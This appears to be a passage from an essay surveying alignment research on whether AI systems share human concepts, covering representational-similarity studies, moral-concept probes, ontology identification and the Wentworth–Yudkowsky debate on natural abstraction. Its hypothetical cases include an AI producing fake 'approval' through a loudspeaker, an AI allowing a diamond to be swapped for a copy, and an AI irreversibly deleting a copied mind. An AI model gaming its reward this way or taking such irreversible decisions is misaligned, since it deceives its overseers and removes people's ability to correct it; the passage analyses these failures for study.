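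Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned whether 1,024 images were enough to measure similarity between models. In a small collection, almost anything with wheels may count as a neighbour of a car. With millions of images, an image model can find cars photographed in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car. Both sets of neighbours are sensible, but they don't overlap. For one vision model and one language model, the similarity score based on ten neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million.

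Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the size of the collection can't explain the whole fall. When the researchers always counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, agreement between the vision model and the language model stayed about the same. The two kinds of model seem to group items into similar broad categories, but they match much less on which members of a category are most alike.

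Longer captions increased the agreement between language and vision models, but the improvement stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words, although the AI-written captions ran to as many as 500. By then, RSA between vision and language models was 51% to 58% of its level between different vision models. Within a single class of images it was 77% to 85%, so the language models had also captured much of the finer detail.

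These results fit conditional convergence well, since systems with the same kind of input agree much more than systems with different kinds. They are less reassuring about alignment, which often depends on fine distinctions. For example, two systems could agree that a pair of documents are consent forms and still disagree about which patient consented.

### Similar representations with different uses

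Even a high similarity score wouldn't prove that two systems reason in the same way. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, though most of its analysis covers 14 of the models. The models were slightly more alike on questions they mostly failed. The average CKA between models was 0.897 on questions that at most four answered correctly and 0.830 on questions that at least ten answered correctly. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard questions and 0.89 on easy ones, perhaps because there are fewer ways to get a calculation right.

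They also split each network at the layer where its internal activity first showed whether it would answer correctly. The CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. A simple detector trained to predict when one model would answer correctly was right 66% of the time on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. But deleting the information that the detector used changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers. Two systems can therefore contain the same information without either using it much.

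Surprisingly, untrained networks with random weights had a higher CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Some of the similarity between language models must therefore come from their design rather than from what they learned about the world. These scores are raw CKA on at most a few hundred questions per group, and Gröger and colleagues found large accidental similarities under those conditions. The groups of hard and easy questions were about the same size, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the scores themselves. The later layers may also have scored low simply because they prepare the next piece of text, and the models divide text into pieces differently.

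Similarity scores also can't show what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state in an animal's brain normally occurs when the animal sees a dog, but a horse in poor light also triggers it. We want to say that the state represents dogs and that the horse caused a mistake, but the pattern of causes fits "dog, or horse in poor light" just as well.

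The same problem arises with the vault. Two AI systems could arrange thousands of videos identically because both respond to diamonds, or because both respond to anything that looks like a diamond on camera. Landau and Keren recommend studying what the rest of the system does with a state, and how that contributes to the system's success or failure. If a security system ignores a "diamond" state whenever it detects a picture in front of the lens, that is some evidence that the system tracks more than appearances.

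### Familiar materials and unfamiliar molecules

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) extends the comparison beyond the everyday subjects of photographs and captions to 59 models that process molecules, materials or proteins. Some receive the three-dimensional positions of atoms, and others receive a molecule written as a string of letters. Models with different kinds of input still represented small molecules in similar ways, and their representations were more alike than those of vision and language models in the original study. Models that predicted a material's energy more accurately also had representations closer to the best model's.

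The pattern was different for inputs unlike the training data. On materials that most of the relevant models had trained on, the good models agreed and the weak models were each wrong in their own way. Nearly all the models did badly on large, complex molecules, which were unfamiliar, yet they represented almost the same information and left out the same important features. High agreement can mean that every system has found the right structure or that every system has missed it, and developers who use one AI system to check another would need to know which is the case.

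On familiar materials, two models with different designs but the same training data were more alike than two with the same design but different data. On the unfamiliar molecules, design mattered more. This supports the view that shared data produces much of the convergence, though the study did not compare the models with chemists.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) found in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that language models and text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks like search, agree more about common English words than about rare ones. Their results suggest that the noise in a word's representation is inversely proportional to the square root of the word's frequency, so a word that is 100 times rarer would have about ten times as much noise. People often write about harm, but rarely about someone replacing a camera feed with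 last night's recording. If the same rule applies to concepts, those needed to detect unusual tampering would be among the least reliably shared.

### Comparisons on moral concepts

A few recent studies have compared models with people on moral concepts. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) examined the internal representations of 23 models, using 251,334 human judgements of which moral category an everyday action belongs to and how strongly. For each category, they averaged a model's representations of the clearest examples to get a prototype. They then measured whether opposite categories had opposite prototypes, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction).

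| Pair of categories | Average similarity of the prototypes | Models with a similarity above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and subversion | 0.65 | 21 of 23 |
| Care and harm | 0.31 | 18 of 23 |
| Fairness and cheating | −0.29 | 4 of 23 |
| Loyalty and betrayal | −0.56 | 2 of 23 |
| Sanctity and degradation | −0.75 | 0 of 23 |

A model's prototypes for care and harm could be similar even if it represents the difference clearly, because helping a sick friend and hurting a sick friend have a lot in common as topics. So the table doesn't show the alarming result that most models cannot tell care from harm. Care and harm were the easiest pair to recover from the models' activity with a simple linear formula, although even the best model's activity explained only 34% of the variation in people's judgements.

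The researchers also tested whether models rank cases as people do, for example by treating a killing as a clearer case of harm than a slap. The best correlations for each model and category averaged 0.37, and none exceeded 0.55. Each human judgement came from a single person, and people disagree about these rankings, so another person's rankings wouldn't have matched them perfectly either.

The most important result for alignment is that a model can learn to give the right answers about moral cases without organising those cases as people do. When Li and colleagues trained four models to give the human judgements as answers, accuracy rose to between 69% and 78%, but the similarity between the models' internal arrangement of the cases and people's hardly changed from about 0.05. Training the internal arrangement directly raised the similarity to between 0.24 and 0.28, and also made the models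 harder to trick in most tests.

Other studies of internal representations are more favourable. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models separate moral categories much as people do, and learn to do so before any training on how to behave. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), which covers only the OLMo family of models, found a separate direction for each kind of moral concern, with a component shared by all of them. But the directions did not fall into the two groups that some psychologists propose, one for concerns about individuals and one for concerns about holding communities together. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Li and colleagues, because a model can separate clear cases of harm from clear cases of cheating without ranking the cases within each category as people would.

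*Value Entanglement* (2026) found that representations from OpenAI's and Google's text-embedding models mix moral goodness with grammatical goodness. It scored sentences along a "morally good" direction and a "grammatically good" direction in these representations. The moral scores correlated 0.82 with people's moral ratings, but the grammar scores correlated more strongly with people's moral ratings (0.68) than with their grammar ratings (0.14). A test of morality alone would have missed this and looked like strong evidence for a shared concept. The paper also examined models' answers, which mixed the two to a lesser degree.

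These studies deal with broad categories such as care, fairness and goodness. They provide little evidence about narrower concepts like consent or sensor tampering. For those, developers would need examples that separate the concept from whatever usually accompanies it.

### Data that people have already selected

The critical essay that questioned whether even a gas has observer-independent variables also offers an explanation for the measured convergence between models. People photograph cars and write about them, so a vision model and a language model that learn about cars are learning from two records of the same human activity. Most cameras capture roughly the light that human eyes can see, and most microphones capture roughly the range that human ears can hear. On this view, models are converging on the human-scale world as people have measured it, helped by similarities in how the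 models work.

Satellite images and medical scans reflect human choices too, so adding them would not solve the problem. But the essay suggests that a model trained only on quantum simulations or on the large-scale structure of the universe might develop concepts with no counterpart in everyday life.

I think this is a strong objection to the claim that any capable mind would arrive at our concepts. The world may still limit which concepts work, but existing comparisons can't separate the world's influence from the influence of the people who recorded it. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) avoids this problem by proposing a more modest hypothesis, that capable models converge if they learn the same environment. It reports experiments that support the hypothesis, though a model's architecture also limited the convergence.

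For alignment, the selection is partly good news, because a system trained on human records should share many concepts with people whether or not those concepts are universal. But this reason for optimism depends on how companies currently train AI, which they could change. The records also leave out whatever people failed to notice or preferred not to write down, so a system could have the same blind spots.

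The effect of new data would depend on whether it replaces the human records or adds to them. An AI that runs a chemical plant might learn from thousands of vibration and pressure readings that nobody has described in words. If developers added these readings to ordinary text, the system would still have as many examples of consent as before, so it could keep the human concept while doing more of its reasoning with variables outside the overlap. If they trained it only on the readings, it would have no examples of consent to learn from.

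A direct test would use recordings that people had not selected, such as those from robots that wander at random with infrared cameras and sonar. Researchers could train a model on these recordings and measure how many labelled examples it needs to learn "door", "person" and "injured person". If it needed about as few as a model trained on ordinary photographs, the convergence would be due mostly to the world's structure, whereas needing many more would mean it was due mostly to people's choices about what to photograph.

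## Do shared concepts stay shared when an AI changes its model of the world or acts in new situations?

A model that learned "door" and "injured person" from a robot's recordings would know them only from the doors and injuries the robot encountered. Concepts learned from human writing are similarly limited, because people have written only about situations they have been in or thought of. Alignment also depends on how an AI applies these concepts in situations nobody has considered, perhaps after it has given up the model of the world in which it learned them.

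### Past agreement and new cases

The philosopher Saul Kripke explained the difficulty with addition. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57 and now works out that 68 + 57 = 125. All their earlier sums fit ordinary addition, but they fit an operation called "quus" just as well:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Kripke imagined a person who has only ever added numbers below 57 and is now asked for 68 + 57. The answer is 125 if "plus" means addition, but 5 if it means "quus", a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke asked what in the person's past use of "plus" makes 125 the right answer. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, ask the same question about language models, with training data in place of the person's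 past sums.

One answer is that learners have built-in preferences, and plus is a simpler rule than quus. This probably explains why people extend rules in the same way, but an AI would then have to share people's preferences among rules as well as their data. Kripke's own answer was that other speakers correct anyone who extends a rule differently. But as Barman and colleagues point out, a model under test is checked only against a benchmark, a fixed list of judgements about fixed cases.

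Even a simple rule can be hard to learn from examples. In one set of experiments on addition, models were almost perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range of lengths the models could handle, some considerably, but accuracy still collapsed beyond that range. An AI that can write and run a short program avoids this problem because people wrote down the rule for addition long ago, but it can't do the same for consent because nobody has written down that rule.

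People and models can also agree about which features matter to a concept but disagree about which things it covers. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) showed people and five models a picture of an object with an invented name, followed by an altered version, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 whether both could have that name. Thirty people gave 2,400 ratings of 800 pairs. The models and the people broadly agreed about which alterations mattered, and shape affected both groups' ratings more than texture did. But the models still applied the name to altered objects that people rejected. The models were small or are now dated, so newer ones may do better.

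More feedback of the same kind can't guarantee the right boundary. Friedl and colleagues proved that no training method that judges a system only by its behaviour is certain to produce an honest one, even if all the feedback is correct, because a human simulator could behave identically to an honest system during training. The theorem doesn't show that a dishonest system is the likely result. Comparing several AI systems may not help either, since models of matter agreed with one another about unfamiliar molecules while missing the same features.

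### Carrying a goal into a new model

If an AI's goal refers to things in its model of the world, replacing the model can leave the goal referring to nothing. The reference article *ontology identification* gives an extreme example. Designers who know nothing of nuclear physics build an AI to make diamonds, which they define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They allow it to consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms. When it sees evidence of nuclear physics, its best remaining hypothesis is that a gigantic computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its webcam. It then tries to make diamonds in the supposed world outside that computer, with unpredictable effects on our world.

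An agent could instead translate its goal into the new model, as de Blanc proposed in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). Suppose U₀(o) is the value of each state o in the old model. A map φ gives the probability φ(o | s) that a state s in the new model counts as the old state o. The value of the new state is then

U₁(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U₀(o),

where the sum runs over all the old states.

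The method looks for φ and a second map, from old states to new ones, without using the names of the states. If the agent translates a state into the other model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the prediction it would have made without translating. The two models should also predict nearly the same sensor readings. The method measures every mismatch by KL divergence and makes the total as small as it can.

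In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, can tell when it is at either end, and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. A simple search found a map that matches the new ends to the old ends, the new second position to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle position maps to the old second or third with a probability of about one half each. The right-hand end is still worth 1 and every other position 0, as most people would expect.

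The uncertainty about the middle doesn't affect the result here because both old positions it might match are worth 0. If the goal had been to stand in the old third position, the middle would have been worth about 0.5. The paper describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also doesn't cover an agent that gains new sensors, which is a serious gap for an AI that builds its own instruments.

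### The copied diamond

The same method can be tried on the vault. The old model has two states, "diamond present", worth 1, and "diamond absent", worth 0. The AI then learns that a thief could take the diamond and leave an atom-for-atom copy. The new model has a third state, "replaced by a copy". If φ gives this state probability p of counting as "present", its value is

p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p.

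Suppose the AI can prevent the swap, but doing so lowers its utility by 0.1. Guarding the diamond is then worth 0.9 and allowing the theft is worth p, so an AI with p = 0.95 will let the thief in.

No one has encountered such a copy, so no past observation shows how to treat one. Every value of p fits the record of whether diamonds were present or absent equally well, so the record can't change an AI's beliefs about p.

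The matching method does give a value, p = 1, because the copy produces the same sensor readings as the original. The old model predicts those readings correctly only if it treats the copy as "present", so the mismatch is −log₂ p bits, which is one bit at p = ½ and zero only at p = 1. The copy also stays on its pedestal and responds to every action just as the diamond would, so the rest of the calculation favours p = 1 too.

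This is the right answer for an owner who cares only about what the diamond looks like and does. But if the old model's only sensor was a camera, a picture of a diamond in front of the lens would also count as "present". If the old model included reaching into the vault, it could distinguish the picture from the diamond, because there would be nothing in the vault to touch. It still could not distinguish the copy from the original, because they differ only in their history, and the old model had no states for history.

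An AI could get indirect evidence from how people treat other replacements. Most people happily exchange one banknote for another, but many would be upset if somebody swapped their wedding ring. This evidence bears on p only if the AI assumes that the diamond resembles one of these cases, and the record of past diamonds doesn't show which. Knowing why the owner values the diamond would help. On de Font-Reaulx's account of values, part of a thing's value comes from its effects, and the copy keeps that part because it cuts glass as well as the original. But much of an heirloom's value may lie in the object itself, and the copy may lack that part. He also warns that such gaps matter more as an AI becomes more capable, because it can bring about more outcomes that nobody has had the chance to react to.

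The AI could also ask its owner whether the copy is acceptable, which helps if it treats p as uncertainty about what the owner wants. Suppose p is 0.5 and guarding the diamond reduces the outcome's value by 0.4. Without asking, the AI does best by guarding the diamond, for a value of 0.6. If it asks first, half the time it learns that the copy is acceptable and gets 1, and half the time it guards the diamond and gets 0.6. The average is 0.8, a gain of 0.2. An AI that treats p as the settled value of a copy relative to a diamond gains nothing by asking. Asking also requires the AI to find its owner in the new model, so the concept "owner" has to survive the change too.

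### Wentworth and Yudkowsky on alien concepts

De Blanc's method assumes that the AI starts with concepts its designers understand, which Yudkowsky doubts. In a list of reasons for pessimism that Wentworth quotes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI's thoughts are not built from the concepts people use, and called the AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He expected that little inside GPT-3 would translate into human thinking, even if we could see past the numbers. His reply to Wentworth's essay was much milder, as one commenter noted, and allowed that an AI might well have a concept of electrons.

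Wentworth thinks this one belief accounts for most of their disagreement. If he came to believe that natural abstraction fails, he would find a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable. In that case, an AI would misread its instructions, and it would be hard to inspect because its internals would correlate only loosely with human concepts. He also expects that its concepts would become more alien as it became more powerful. If natural abstraction mostly works, people could instruct an AI reliably and learn something useful by inspecting it.

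In the extreme case, no translation of a human concept would fit inside the AI. Wentworth thinks it is more realistic that a translation would exist but be very long, so developers would need great precision to instil it. Picking out one of the roughly one million possible 20-bit descriptions takes at least 20 yes-or-no answers. Picking out a description a million bits long takes at least a million.

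Yudkowsky suspected that more of the disagreement was about training. He doubts that machine learning can reliably direct an AI at any goal its builders choose, even if that goal translates briefly into the AI's own concepts. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either. One of his hopes is that developers will find the right concept inside a system and redirect the system's planning towards it. So they mainly disagree about whether the system would contain a suitable concept.

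A model's representation of a concept may change after developers have found it. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examined directions in models' internal activity that track whether a statement is factual. Information represented as factual at the start of a conversation could be represented as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. This happened mainly to topics relevant to the conversation, while the representation of general facts mostly stayed the same. Pushing the model's activity along one of these directions could also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. A direction that developers identified as "true" or "harmful" using ordinary test questions might therefore track something else an hour into a real task.

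### A perfect predictor with the wrong category

Wentworth described how an AI could be highly capable without using human concepts if it modeled the whole world as quantum fields. It could pass a written exam by predicting which marks on the paper would lead a grader to award points. It could hold a conversation by predicting what would follow from each sound it might make. Its model would contain human concepts only in the sense that it simulates people who have them.

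In the discussion that followed, one commenter described how training such a system might go wrong if developers reward it for giving the same moral judgements as a wise philosopher. The system has no simple variable for "the philosopher", so it might instead learn to predict the sound waves in one part of the room, or the contents of one part of a computer's memory. While the philosopher sits in that room, the sound waves contain the philosopher's judgements and the system gets every answer right. Once the philosopher leaves, the same region of air contains only noise or whatever the system plays there, so an AI trying to produce "approval" could play approving words through a loudspeaker.

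The system's predictions are all correct, including those about what the philosopher would have said and what the loudspeaker will do. Its goal refers to the wrong thing, so making it a better predictor would not help.

Another participant replied that developers normally test a model on examples held back from training, that somebody could always be present to supervise, and that a company would notice and fix a product that stopped working. The commenter answered that the held-back examples come from the same room, with the philosopher still in it. After deployment, there may be no human judgement to compare with the system's answer. Constant supervision is realistic for a few important decisions, such as approving the plan for the power grid, but not for millions of small ones.

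The system could also simulate a person and ask whether an outcome would be acceptable. But people answer differently when they are tired, misled or frightened. Developers would have to specify what counts as asking fairly, which requires translating another human concept into quantum fields.

### Whether natural concepts are cheaper

Wentworth offered the quantum-field predictor as a devil's advocate and does not expect anyone to build one. It is an extreme example of the point he made in reply to *Abstractions are not Natural*, that doing without natural concepts takes huge amounts of computation or data. An AI could also use concepts that don't fit the world, but then it would make mistakes. So an AI needs natural concepts to reason correctly without huge amounts of computation or data.

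This reply is convincing against the quantum-field case. A general description of the joint quantum state of 300 particles, each with just two possible states, takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real system therefore has to summarise, and for one that works with people, the concept "philosopher" will be far more useful than the concept "the air in one corner of a room".

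The reply is weaker when several extensions of a concept are about equally simple. Simplicity favours plus over quus, as people do, but "a diamond" and "a diamond that nobody has swapped" are both short descriptions, and an AI that tracks thefts will have variables for both. If either is simpler, it is the first, because the AI doesn't have to remember where the diamond came from. The owner of an heirloom would want the second, so choosing the simplest concept could give the wrong one.

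Feedback also corrects one kind of mistake more readily than the other. An AI that extends addition wrongly will get wrong totals, and somebody will eventually notice. An AI that wrongly counts copies as diamonds still predicts the vault perfectly and does no worse by its own standard. The pressure to reason correctly with little computation therefore gives the AI good variables to choose from, but doesn't make it choose the one its owner meant.

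### Questions that human concepts leave open

Sometimes the AI cannot go wrong in this way because people have not decided what they mean. Someone who wants as much diamond as possible may never have asked whether carbon-14 counts. It forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. According to *ontology identification*, whether a chimpanzee is a person is the same sort of question. People can agree about the size of its frontal cortex, its capacity for empathy and its lack of grammar, and still disagree about how much the chimpanzee matters. Any rule that redefines "person" in terms of parts of the brain will settle the question, so choosing the rule is partly a moral decision.

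Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default for such changes. When something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should value that instead. If people valued warmth and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles, they should go on valuing warm summers. This works when the old concept corresponds to one thing in the new model. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of fireplaces as a single thing, they would have to choose what to value once they learned that the two are different. The copied diamond similarly splits a concept into a kind of material and a particular object with a history.

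If minds could be copied, the concept of a person would no longer have a single clear meaning. Suppose someone agrees to a medical trial and a machine then makes an exact copy of their mind. The original and the copy both remember agreeing, but our concept of consent developed in a world where each person had only one future self. It isn't clear whether the agreement binds both, or whether one may withdraw on behalf of the other.

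A probabilistic map would give an answer, but only with moral assumptions built in. Suppose the old states are "I do well", worth 1, and "I do badly", worth 0. If I am copied and one copy does well while the other does badly, the map has to divide a total probability of 1 between the two old states, so it can't treat both copies as fully me. If both do well, their two good lives together can be worth at most 1, the same as one good life. Some people would accept these conclusions and others wouldn't, but nobody chose them by valuing their own future before copying was possible.

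People's values may also change when they learn something new about themselves. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) considers an egoist who comes to accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that personal identity is a matter of degree. The egoist no longer has a single "future self" to care about. The essay suggests that a reasonable egoist would begin to care somewhat about people who are partly the same person as the egoist. Someone who already cared equally about everybody's pleasure would have little to change. An AI that had perfectly learned the egoist's earlier values could not have found this answer in them, because the egoist had not yet worked it out.

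Anyone who understood what the loudspeaker was doing would say it was not the philosopher's approval, so an AI that treats it as approval doesn't share the human concept. But people could know all the facts about copied minds and still be undecided, and an AI that is equally undecided shares their concept. The copied diamond depends on the owner. If they have said that the original was their grandmother's, an AI that accepts the copy has misunderstood them, but if they have never thought about it, they may not yet have a view for the AI to misunderstand.

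An AI could often tell whether a human concept settles a new case by predicting whether well-informed people would agree about it. Where they would disagree, the AI can't work out what to do from the concept alone. If it deletes one of two copied minds because its model of the world treats them as the same person, it has decided for people whether the copies are the same person, and they may be unable to reverse the decision.
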